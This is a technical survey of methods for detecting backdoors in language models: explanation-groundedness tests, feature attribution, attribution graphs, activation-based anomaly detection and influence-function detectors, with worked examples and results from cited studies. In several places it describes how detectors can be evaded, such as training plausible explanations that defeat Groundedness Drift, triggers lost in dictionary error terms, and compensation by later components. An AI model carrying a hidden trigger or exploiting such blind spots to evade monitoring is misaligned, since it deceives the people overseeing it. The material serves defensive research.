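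The backdoors in these experiments were instructions in the prompt, such as an order to answer C whenever "cf" appears, rather than rules trained into the weights. Li and colleagues warn that smaller models may reason too poorly for the method to work on trained backdoors. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested an adapted version on two 7-billion-parameter models with backdoors in their weights. At a false positive rate of at most 5%, it missed at least 42% of attacks in every setting, and usually more than 90%.

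### Checking whether the explanation fits the input

Liu and Zou's own method, Groundedness Drift, doesn't judge the quality of the reasoning. It requests a label and a one-sentence summary, then checks whether the summary has anything to do with the input:

D = 1 − max(G_lex, G_tfidf).

G_lex is the share of the summary's words, excluding common ones such as "the", that also appear in the input. G_tfidf is the summary's similarity to the closest-matching clause of the input, with more weight on rarer words. A D near 1 means the summary is unrelated to the input.

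Suppose a model sorts news into world, sports, business or science and technology. A short article reads: "United win cup final. The striker scored twice on Saturday. Fans filled the streets until midnight." A clean model answers "sports" and writes, "United won the cup final after the striker scored twice." Six of its seven content words, all but "won", are in the article, so D is at most 0.14. Now suppose someone adds a trigger to the last sentence. The model answers "science and technology" and writes, "A company launches a faster phone." None of those content words is in the article, so D is 1.

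Liu and Zou tested Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on five datasets: two of film reviews and one each of question types, toxic comments and news topics. The four types of attack used rare words, a fixed sentence, pairs of rare words and an ordinary-looking sentence. For each poisoned model, they measured D on 256 clean examples and set a separate threshold for each label, so that a suspicious "sports" answer is compared with clean "sports" answers. They aimed for a false positive rate of 5%.

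On the four datasets other than news, the AUROC was at least 0.983 in every setting, and at most 2% of attacks went undetected. On news, the AUROC for Qwen dropped to 0.749 when the trigger was the ordinary-looking sentence, and half the attacks went undetected. For Mistral, the AUROC in the same setting was 0.996. The actual false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%.

ONION, an older method that looks for words whose removal makes a text more fluent, detected some triggers much better than others. On Qwen, its AUROC was 0.986 for rare-word triggers on the question dataset, but between 0.36 and 0.55 on all five datasets when the trigger was an ordinary-looking sentence.

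Counting shared words probably works so well because the attacks trained the model to change only its label. The poisoned data didn't train it to support the new label with material from the article, so its summaries often had little connection to the text.

### The keep and drop tests

An attacker could train the explanation too. The model might then answer "science and technology" but summarise the article as "The striker scored twice in the cup final", which gives a D of 0. For such cases Liu and Zou add a further stage, Unsupported Groundedness, which asks the model for a label and exact quotations that support it. Two tests then check whether the label depends on the quotations:

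- The keep test gives the model only the quoted words. It counts against the label if the model now chooses a different one.
- The drop test removes the quoted words and gives the model the rest. It counts against the label if the model still chooses the same one.

Suppose the model quotes "United win cup final" and "scored twice" in support of "science and technology". Given only those words, it answers "sports", so the keep test counts against the label. Without them, the text still contains the trigger and the model still answers "science and technology", so the drop test also counts against the label. The detector then runs the model on each part of the article separately. The model labels the headline and the first sentence "sports", and labels only the sentence with the trigger "science and technology". Four of the five checks therefore count against the label, for a score of 0.8.

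A clean article can also fail some of these checks. Without the trigger, the model answers "sports" and the article passes the keep test. It fails the drop test, however, because the word "striker" is enough to produce the same label. If the model also misclassifies the sentence about fans in the streets as world news, the score is 0.4. An answer with plenty of support is especially likely to fail the drop test, since deleting two quotations leaves most of the evidence in place. Liu and Zou therefore compare each score with those of clean examples and don't treat one failure as proof.

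The detector also calculates a second score from the quotations alone. The model classifies each quotation separately, and the score is the largest share of votes for any label other than the original, minus the original label's share. In the example, the model labels both quotations "sports", which gives the maximum score of 1. The detector uses whichever of the two scores is more unusual for a clean article.

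Liu and Zou tested this on Qwen and the news dataset, with models trained to give both the attacker's label and a plausible explanation. The table shows the range across the four attack families.

| Measure | Groundedness Drift | Unsupported Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.365–0.565 | 0.630–0.670 |
| Attacks that got through at a 10% false positive rate | 69–92% | 46–63% |
| Attacks that got through at a 20% false positive rate | 46–86% | 43–51% |

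Groundedness Drift did worse than guessing against three of the four families, which means the trained explanations tended to share more words with the article than honest ones did. Unsupported Groundedness did better but still missed about half the attacks. It also requires many model calls, about nine for an average clean article.

When Liu and Zou counted only triggered articles with valid quotations, between 50% and 68% of attacks still went undetected, so malformed quotations don't explain the misses. One weakness is that the model chooses which words to quote. If it quotes the sentence containing the trigger, those words alone produce the attacker's label and removing them restores the correct one, so both tests count in favour of the attacker's label.

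A model's stated reason is weaker evidence than a measured dependence, because the training that planted the label can also plant the explanation. If a checker deletes the question and gets the same answer, the answer didn't depend on the question, whatever reasons the model gave. The keep and drop tests measure dependence only on passages that the model has picked. A checker can avoid that problem by choosing the deletions at random, though this takes more calls to the model. But a scrambled or shortened text may be unlike anything in the model's training, so the model's answer to it may reveal little about how it handles normal text.

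### Clean decisions that rest on one word

All the tests on the input treat an answer as suspicious when it depends on very little of that input, but ordinary answers often do too. In "The film was not good", deleting "not" reverses the meaning. A model that handles the sentence correctly has to be very sensitive to that word, so "not" could easily get a high gradient-attention score. The name of a country can matter just as much in a question about its capital. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, about one clean sentence in twenty will raise an alarm, and sentences like these may well be among them.

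A checker can tell "not" from a trigger by adding each word to other sentences. "Not" makes "good" negative but "bad" more positive, so its effect depends on the words around it, whereas the trigger "mn" makes every review negative. A checker who finds a suspicious word can insert it into a few dozen trusted examples with different labels and see whether the model then gives them all the same label. STRIP does something similar when it blends a triggered picture with clean ones.

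Developers may want certain words to determine the label regardless of context, so a word that forces the same label everywhere isn't necessarily a trigger. For example, a toxicity classifier may flag every comment that contains a certain slur, and a customer-service model may send every message with the word "refund" to the billing team. The insertion test can also miss a trigger that is a writing style or a sentence structure, because there is no single word to move.

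A test on inputs can show that "refund" and "mn" are each enough to determine the answer, but it can't show whether "refund" does so through features the model also uses for other billing questions while "mn" works through a separate mechanism.

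## Adding up the internal features behind an output

A checker has to look at the model's activations to find out whether "refund" and "mn" work through different mechanisms. The most literal approach is to split the score for an answer into contributions, decide which are ordinary, and calculate how confident the model would be with only the ordinary ones.

The standard technique is direct logit attribution, which relies on the final vector being a sum. When a model chooses between two answers, only the difference between their logits matters. Researchers call this difference the margin. Subtracting the second answer's column of the unembedding matrix from the first answer's column gives a direction, u. A component that adds the vector v to the sum contributes v · u to the margin. A positive contribution favours the first answer and a negative one favours the second. With the model's rescaling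 held fixed, the contributions add up to the margin m, and the probability of the first answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

### A worked support gap

Suppose a model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". The table below gives invented contributions to the margin in favour of "positive", for an enthusiastic review and for a lukewarm one that contains a trigger. The bias is the same for every review, and the error is the part of the margin that the checker's list of features doesn't reproduce.

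| Part of the margin | Clean review | Review with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | +1.5, +1.0, +0.8 | −0.4, −0.2, +0.1 |
| Bias | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Error | +0.1 | 0 |
| One rarely active unit | 0 | +6.3 |
| Total | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.973 | 0.998 |
| Probability from ordinary features and bias alone | 0.971 | 0.43 |

The model is almost equally confident about both reviews. But without the rare unit, it would have leaned slightly towards "negative" on the second one. As a formula,

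support gap = p(total margin) − p(margin from ordinary contributions).

It is less than 0.01 for the clean review and about 0.57 for the one with the trigger.

Measuring the gap in probabilities can make a fully active backdoor hard to detect. If someone puts the trigger in the enthusiastic review, the margin rises to 9.9, but ordinary features already made the model 97% sure, so the gap is only about 0.03. A checker could instead measure the gap in the margin, where the rare unit adds 6.3 in both reviews, but this would also flag large contributions that make no practical difference to the answer.

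The example also assumes an optimistically small error. If the error supplied 2.0 of the clean review's margin of 3.6, the ordinary part would give a probability of 0.83, leaving a gap of 0.14. If the error supplied 3.5, the gap would be 0.45, not far below that of the triggered review.

### Feature dictionaries and their error terms

The contributions in the table come from features, because whole attention heads and feedforward blocks each do too many unrelated jobs. A sparse autoencoder writes an activation vector x as

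x = b + Σ h(j) d(j) + e, summing over every feature j in the dictionary.

Here h(j) is how active feature j is, d(j) is its direction, b is a constant and e is the error. Feature j contributes h(j) × (d(j) · u) to the margin, and the error contributes e · u. Training makes e short on average, but a short e can still affect the margin noticeably if it points along u.

Real dictionaries have non-negligible errors. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders, dictionaries that read a feedforward block's input and predict its output. In their cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later blocks. Their largest dictionary for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a dictionary with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. When they replaced all the small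 model's feedforward blocks with the dictionary, the modified model's top next token matched the original's on only half the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model had predicted with more than 80% confidence, which matter most for this check.

Odd but harmless text can make the error much larger. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. In the resulting graph, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A large unexplained share may mean only that the dictionary's training data contained little text of that kind.

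The error can also contain much of the signal that a backdoor needs. *LLM Forensics* trained some dictionaries on text without the trigger, as someone who didn't know the trigger would have to. It then replaced the 8-billion-parameter model's activations at layer 15 with the dictionary's reconstruction, which discards the error. In the runs it examined most closely, the model still switched to French on only 16% of triggered prompts and never switched to German. The best dictionaries trained on text with a trigger in 1% of examples preserved 82% of the French switches and 92% of the German ones.

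A checker therefore can't safely classify the error. Counting it as ordinary support could hide a backdoor like this one, but counting it as suspicious would flag prompts that merely contain unusual spelling.

### Tracing support back to the prompt

Direct attribution credits only the features that write to the output, but those features usually depend on earlier ones. An attribution graph, like the one for the invented acronym, follows these dependencies back to the prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and rescaling fixed, replace the feedforward blocks with transcoder features, and add the error back wherever the features fall short. The resulting model gives exactly the original output for that one prompt. Each link from a source s to a target t has the weight

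A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The links into a feature add up to its input.

To find how much a feature affects the answer through all possible routes, they take the absolute values of the links and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled links, the total influence along paths of every length is

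B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

When they switched features off, this influence predicted the change in the output significantly better than direct contributions did. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds such graphs for models that already have transcoders.

Two scores measure how much of a graph is explained rather than attributed to errors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that runs all the way back to the prompt. For one representative prompt, a cross-layer dictionary had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Errors enter at every step, so they leave more of a longer path unexplained. If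 features explain 80% of the input at each of two steps, they explain only 64% of the whole path.

A replacement score of 0.61 suggests how much of a normal output can lack a traceable cause, but it doesn't imply a support gap of 0.39, because the score ignores whether an influence favours or opposes the answer. The scores depend on how many nodes the researcher keeps. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58. A checker therefore has to prune the suspect prompt's graph in the same way as the trusted ones.

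Holding attention fixed also leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but it didn't show why the model had attended to that letter rather than A or C. If a trigger had directed the model's attention to B, the graph might have looked much the same.

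Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled much of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's attention score depends on the product of two vectors, one from the position doing the attending and one from the position it attends to. Each vector is a sum of features, a bias and an error, so the score splits into a contribution for each pair of terms, one from each vector. On the same question, they found heads that attended to "correct answer" features, which were active on 1945. Moving those features to another option could change the model's choice. The method explains each score separately, so it doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to the other positions.

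Two tools from 2026 extend this work. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built replacement models with both transcoders and interpretable attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes them available for Qwen3-1.7B. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lets users view an attention head's behaviour across a wide range of text, which could help a checker judge whether the head is behaving unusually on a suspect prompt.

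### When other components take over

A checker may prefer to measure a feature's contribution by removing the feature and rerunning the model. This captures indirect effects, but the rest of the model may compensate for the removal.

Kamath and colleagues encountered this when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later stopped after "Aunt". The model completed it with "Sally". To prevent that completion, they had to interfere with 3% to 10% of the attention heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to interfere with fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stopped attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer began attending to it instead.

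Such compensation could hide a support gap. In the film example, removing the rare unit should lower the margin from 6.0 to −0.3. If later components added 4.3 in response, the margin would be 4.0, the model would still be 98% confident, and the measured gap would be about 0.02 instead of 0.57. Freezing the other components prevents this, but then the test no longer shows how the model would behave with those components free to respond, which also matters when a checker uses removal to confirm a flag.

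### Deciding which features are normal

Researchers who study explanations of image classifiers call an explanation complete when its contributions add up to the total. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that completeness alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. The 6.3 in the film example counts as unsupported only because someone left the rare unit off the list of ordinary features.

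Rarity alone is a poor basis for that list because most features in a large dictionary are rare. Ameisen and colleagues' 10-million-feature dictionary had an average of 88 features active on each token, so the average feature was active on about one token in 110,000. Most of the features would never activate on a trusted set of a few thousand tokens, so a feature for an obscure disease could look as suspicious as one for a trigger.

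Larger dictionaries reduce the error but make this problem worse, because they split general features into more specific ones. When Ameisen and colleagues looked at 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", they found no feature that was active on all of them, and the features that promoted the word became narrower as the dictionary grew. A checker could group related features, but someone has to decide which ones belong in a group.

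Different dictionaries can also give opposite accounts of the same output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) compares two explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a memorised passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The explanation from separate transcoders for each layer combined general features for lists of present-tense verbs with features for "sell" and related words. The verb features were also active on an invented licence, and weakening them made the model write participles such as "publishing". A cross-layer dictionary had no counterpart to these verb features and traced the answer almost directly to particular words in the licence, as if the model had looked it up.

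Ordinary features account for much of the model's confidence under the first dictionary, but under the second, the same output looks like the result of a hidden rule. Nobody knows exactly how Gemma completes the passage, but the researchers also tested both kinds of dictionary on a tiny network they had built by hand to work in two steps. The cross-layer dictionary reproduced all the network's outputs but skipped the second step. The training objective seems to encourage this, because an early feature can write to many later layers with little extra penalty.

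A dictionary can even add a special case that the original computation lacks. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of every number in a list. One list made up 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned a feature that recognised that list and produced the answer for it. Olah presents this result as preliminary. If the same thing happens with language models, a passage that appears often in a dictionary's training data could produce a false sign of a hidden rule.

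### False recognition without a backdoor

Models can also give confident, unsupported answers because an ordinary mechanism malfunctions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a model recognises something, such as an athlete or a film. Changing these features could make the model refuse questions about things it recognised, or invent details about things it didn't.

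Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport "Michael Batkin", an invented person, plays, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When researchers activated the features for known answers, it named an apparently random sport for Batkin.

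The mechanism also fails without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Features for a known name were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy, and they inhibited the features that would have led it to decline. Suppressing the known-name features strongly enough made the model refuse.

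Recognising Karpathy's name suggests that the model knows something about him, but it isn't evidence for a particular title. A checker who counts only features that bear on the title will find a support gap, even though nobody planted anything. One who also counts name recognition, which is ordinary support in most correct answers, may find no gap. The check also can't establish whether an answer is true. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gemma confidently answered "Dubai" to a question in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, and the recognition features could still steer its answer as they did for correct facts.

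### Feature dictionaries on backdoored models

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, come closest to the worked example. They split the margin between the attacker's label and the original label into feature contributions, using the formula above. They also compared four situations: a clean and a backdoored model, each with and without the trigger in the text. The effect of the backdoor is the part of the change in margin that neither the trigger nor the altered weights produce alone:

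I = (g(PT) − g(PC)) − (g(CT) − g(CC)).

Here g is the margin. The first letter in each pair shows whether the model is poisoned or clean, and the second shows whether the text is triggered or clean. In Gemma-2-9B with three backdoors on news topics, the total change was between 15 and 27, and this interaction made up at least 86.6% of it. Adding the trigger to the clean model's input changed the margin by at most 0.7.

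The features behind the change had four typical patterns. This table gives one example feature for each, with its average activation in the four situations and how much it moved the margin towards the attacker's label.

| Type of feature | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, clean text | Backdoored model, trigger | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 4.34 |
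| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 5.47 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 3.22 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.73 |

Only the interaction feature behaves like the rare unit in the film example. The suppressed feature had the largest effect in the table. It normally supports the correct label, and the backdoor works partly by switching it off. Adding up the active features would miss this, because the suppressed feature is inactive on triggered text and contributes nothing. The mixed feature is active on ordinary text, so a checker would probably list it as normal and then count its extra activation as normal support. To detect either feature, a checker has to know how active each feature should be on a comparable clean input.

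How well the literal check works may depend on how the backdoor got into the model. When the poisoned training examples had false labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 features with the largest effects were interaction features. When they kept their correct labels, only 10 to 16 were interaction features, and 23 to 26 were mixed.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoors without using the trigger or the target label to select features. They found the features whose activations differed most from those on a small clean set, then reset them to the values in a reference model. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, at most 15.4% of attacks succeeded in any setting. With only the original pretrained model, at most 15.2% succeeded on news and film reviews, but up to 28.2% did on a safety dataset. These are the lowest success rates they found without much loss of clean accuracy, and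 someone without triggered examples couldn't tell which settings achieved them.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features that different backdoors have in common. They gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and ranked features by the change in their average activation. Of the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors, five appeared on at least two of the three lists. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of a sentiment-misclassification backdoor by 96%, although they hadn't used that backdoor to select the feature. Activating another of the five produced the same backdoor's behaviour on 89% of clean prompts.

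The shared features had much less effect on a backdoor made by editing the weights directly. Suppressing any one of them reduced its success by at most 42%. The selection method also used no clean prompts, so unlike Zeng and colleagues' four-way comparison, it can't separate the trigger's effect from general changes that fine-tuning made to the model's behaviour. Still, a small classifier that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on features from a single backdoor recognised triggered prompts for others and outperformed classifiers that used raw activations. If backdoors reuse a few features, a checker could look for those without deciding whether every other feature is normal. Neither team used a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once that can show which features they share.

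The French and German backdoors in *LLM Forensics* are harder for the literal check because they reuse the model's normal mechanisms for language. At layer 15, switching off features in the residual stream reduced the share of French replies from 82% to 3%, but switching off attention features that detected the trigger perfectly had no effect. Some of these perfect detectors may have been like Olah's invented feature, since the team had trained the attention dictionaries on text with extra copies of the trigger.

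By the last layer, the trigger's signal had mostly become an ordinary tendency to produce French. The feature that best identified triggered prompts in that layer was active on 95% of them, but only 19% of its activations came from triggered prompts, and it mainly promoted common French words. A gradient-based attribution method indicated that the layer's top features caused the output, but activating them on clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time, and switching them off didn't stop the backdoor.

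A checker who adds up contributions at that layer would find that normal French features support the French word, and so would see no gap. The gap is in earlier layers, because nothing in the English prompt calls for French. Finding it would require tracing the output back through the middle layers to the trigger, using a dictionary that preserves the signal throughout.

None of these studies scores an output by subtracting the confidence that its normal features explain from its total confidence. Two related methods use attribution graphs to flag bad outputs, though not backdoored ones. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses the graphs to predict whether code written by a model is correct, and reports signals that hold across several programming languages. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trains a classifier on the structure of the graphs to recognise faulty reasoning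 steps. The signs of error were highly predictive but differed between kinds of reasoning task. If the signs of missing support also differ between tasks, a checker would need trusted examples that resemble the suspect prompt, similar to those that Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI use in their attribution-based detectors.

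## Comparing an output with trusted examples

A set of trusted examples lets a checker define normal processing without classifying features one by one. The checker measures some aspect of how the model processes these examples and flags new inputs whose measurements don't fit. The simplest detectors measure activations. Functional attribution, which has done better on backdoored language models, measures how slight changes to the model's weights affect the loss on each output.

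### Distance from normal activations

Suppose a checker records the activations at one layer for every trusted example. Let μ be their average and C their covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation vector x is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The matrix C makes the distance depend on how the activations normally vary. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

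*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this distance on the original "quirky" models, which answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic mistake if it mentions Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so Bob's answer to 12 + 14 is 36. In another dataset, Bob's rule labels a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. Bob's answers still depend on the question, so a test like STRIP, which looks for outputs that don't change with the rest of the input, would have little to detect.

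The trusted set contained only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. The detector then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Mallen and colleagues chose this split because people can usually verify a model's answers only on easy questions. They trained a small classifier, or probe, at each layer to predict Alice's answers, and used the probes' outputs as x. The average AUROC over 11 datasets was as high as 0.95, and close to 1 on most of the datasets where the model had clearly learned both rules.

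But every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice" and none of Bob's did. A detector could score well just by reacting to the name.

### EleutherAI's mixed results

Johnston and colleagues made this harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Only four of the Alice-like names appeared in the trusted set, and the test questions used other names, so an unfamiliar name no longer identified Bob's rule. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better after this change on every dataset except modular addition.

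The detectors responded to more than wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.83 on questions where the two rules gave the same answer and 0.79 where they gave different ones.

The team also tried attribution patching, which estimates, for each attention head, how much the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if the head's output were replaced with its average value. The detector then uses these estimated effects instead of activations. A checker can therefore look for a pattern of contributions that is unusual compared with the trusted set, without having to decide which contributions are ordinary.

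Attribution didn't consistently improve detection in EleutherAI's *MAD research update* (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection). Among detectors that scored one input at a time on Mistral, the best average AUROC was 0.87, from Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. The best attribution detector of this kind reached 0.85, and combining attribution with activations didn't improve on activations alone. Attribution did have one clear success, on questions about whether one sentence implies another. An attribution detector reached 0.96 on these, while the matching activation detector scored 0.51, about chance.

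A detector that could examine a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs averaged 0.94. It looked for directions in which the batch varied more than the trusted set did. Bob's answers all follow one rule, so they can form a visible group. EleutherAI notes that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a different type.

The results were worse on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, and whether Llama had learned to treat the two sets of names differently on the test questions.

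| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama learned both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Implication between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |

A detector can't find a rule that the model never learned, which explains the last two rows but not the population and sentiment datasets. The population dataset had another problem, because the correct answer was "yes" for every easy question in the trusted set and "no" for every hard one in the test. But Mistral's detectors still averaged 0.91 despite the same reversal.

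One of the Llama detectors resembles the check for rarely active features. It used a sparse autoencoder to count the features that were active on a test input but had never been active on the trusted set. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 on all five arithmetic datasets and 0.48 on population. Its scores correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's, so the feature dictionary added almost no information. The dictionary came from Llama before fine-tuning, so it might have lacked features for Bob's rule.

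What did predict success was how far apart the two rules were in activation space. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* measures this as

S = |μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)|² / (total variance of the activations),

where μ(Alice) and μ(Bob) are the average activations on each person's questions. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A checker can't calculate S in advance, because doing so takes examples of the hidden rule in use. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that its methods couldn't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

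### Influence functions

Two inputs can produce similar activations even when the model's outputs on them depend on different weights. Influence functions measure this dependence more directly than activations do. They come from statistics, where they estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

The calculation uses the model's loss on an example, which is −log p, where p is the probability of the output in question. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.105, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. If w* stands for the trained weights, ℓ for the loss on a training example and φ for the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a new example, the influence is

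IF = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*).

The gradients ∇φ and ∇ℓ measure how φ and ℓ respond to a small change in each weight. The Hessian H measures how sharply the total training loss curves around w*. Suppose a model has one weight, and increasing it raises the loss on the training example at a rate of 2 and the loss on the new example at a rate of 3. Suppose also that the curvature is 10. Increasing the training example's coefficient in the total loss then changes the weight by −2/10 per unit, so the loss on the new example changes by 3 × −0.2 = −0.6 per unit. The negative sign means the training example supports the model's output on the new one.

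The formula fails for neural networks. Some combinations of weights can change without affecting the training loss, so their curvature is zero and H has no inverse. For a large model, H is also far too big to calculate.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by sampling many slightly different versions of the model. They start at w* and repeatedly apply the update

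w → w − (ε/2) × (nβ g + γ(w − w*)) + random noise with variance ε.

Here g is the average gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, n is the number of examples available, and ε sets the step size. The term with β keeps the model good at its task, and the term with γ pulls it back towards w*. The noise makes it wander. At each step, Kreer and colleagues record the loss on every example they want to compare. The influence of one example on another is then the negative of the covariance between their losses:

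BIF = −Cov(ℓ, φ).

If two examples rely on the same weights, damaging those weights raises both losses. When H is invertible, the leading term of the covariance between the losses matches the classical formula.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining small image classifiers on random subsets of their data and comparing the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. The method performed about as well as the best existing approximation. It did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They don't yet know how best to choose ε, β and γ, particularly for language models.

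### Functional attribution

Lyons Keenan and colleagues turned this into a detector, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It needs no training data or correct labels because it compares the new input with trusted examples and calculates each loss using the model's own answer. If a backdoored classifier labels a picture of a frog "aeroplane", the loss measures how strongly the model still predicts "aeroplane" as its weights change.

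Raw covariance would give too much weight to inputs whose loss varies a lot, so the standard version of the detector uses the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both losses. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. The detector averages it over the trusted set and flags inputs with a low average.

The table below shows invented losses at four sampled versions of a model.

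| Sample | Trusted example | Clean test input | Triggered test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with trusted example | | 0.98 | 0 |

The trusted losses differ from their average of 0.25 by −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The clean losses differ from their own average by −0.135, −0.065, 0.075 and 0.125. Multiplying each pair of deviations and adding the products gives 0.046. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(0.05 × 0.0437), gives a correlation of 0.98. For the triggered input, the deviations are 0.005, −0.005, −0.005 and 0.005. Their products with the trusted deviations add up to 0, so the correlation is 0.

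A correlation of 0.98 means that a straight-line relationship with the trusted loss accounts for 96% of the variation in the clean loss, since 0.98² = 0.96. This is the closest the method comes to measuring a support gap, but the 96% is a share of the loss's variation as the weights change, not of the model's confidence. If a model were 99% confident in an output and the correlation were 0.5, we couldn't tell from those two numbers how confident it would have been without its hidden rule.

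### The flat-direction argument

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason why hidden rules should have low correlations. The trusted loss forms a landscape over all possible weights, with w* at the bottom of a valley. The valley is almost flat in some directions and steep in others, where a small change in the weights quickly damages the model's performance on trusted inputs. A backdoor that used the steep directions would probably impair normal performance, and ordinary testing would catch it. So a backdoor that leaves clean behaviour intact should mostly use the flat directions.

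To connect this with correlation, let c(k) be the curvature of the trusted loss in direction k, and let g(k) and g′(k) be the gradients of two inputs' losses in that direction. Then, approximately,

Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) = Σ g(k) g′(k) / (β c(k) + γ), summing over every direction k.

If a trusted input has gradients only in steep directions and a triggered input has gradients only in flat directions, the product of their gradients is zero in every direction, so their covariance is zero.

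Real gradients overlap. Consider an example with one steep direction, where the factor 1 / (β c(k) + γ) is 1, and one flat direction, where it is 4. The steep and flat gradients are 1 and 0.2 for a trusted input, 0.9 and 0.1 for a clean one, and 0.3 and 1 for a triggered one. The trusted input's correlation is 0.99 with the clean input and 0.51 with the triggered one. Because the formula gives flat directions more weight, even a small flat component in the trusted gradient considerably raises its correlation with the triggered input.

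Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the geometry on a network that reads handwritten digits. It has about 12,500 weights, few enough that they could calculate the Hessian. They trained it on clean data and then added a backdoor. The backdoor did spread into flatter directions. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, but reaching the same share for triggered inputs took 1,605.

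But if the gradients of all the inputs had the same sign in every direction, the measured spread would make the correlation only about 7% higher for clean inputs than for triggered ones (1.15 times as high when squared). Clean gradients also agreed in sign with trusted ones more often than triggered gradients did, and that agreement may contribute more to detection than flatness does. Adding the backdoor after clean training could also have favoured flat directions, because the network's weights already worked for clean digits.

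The derivation treats the valley as curved in every direction, which isn't true of real neural networks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer it as an intuition and say it still needs checking on larger models.

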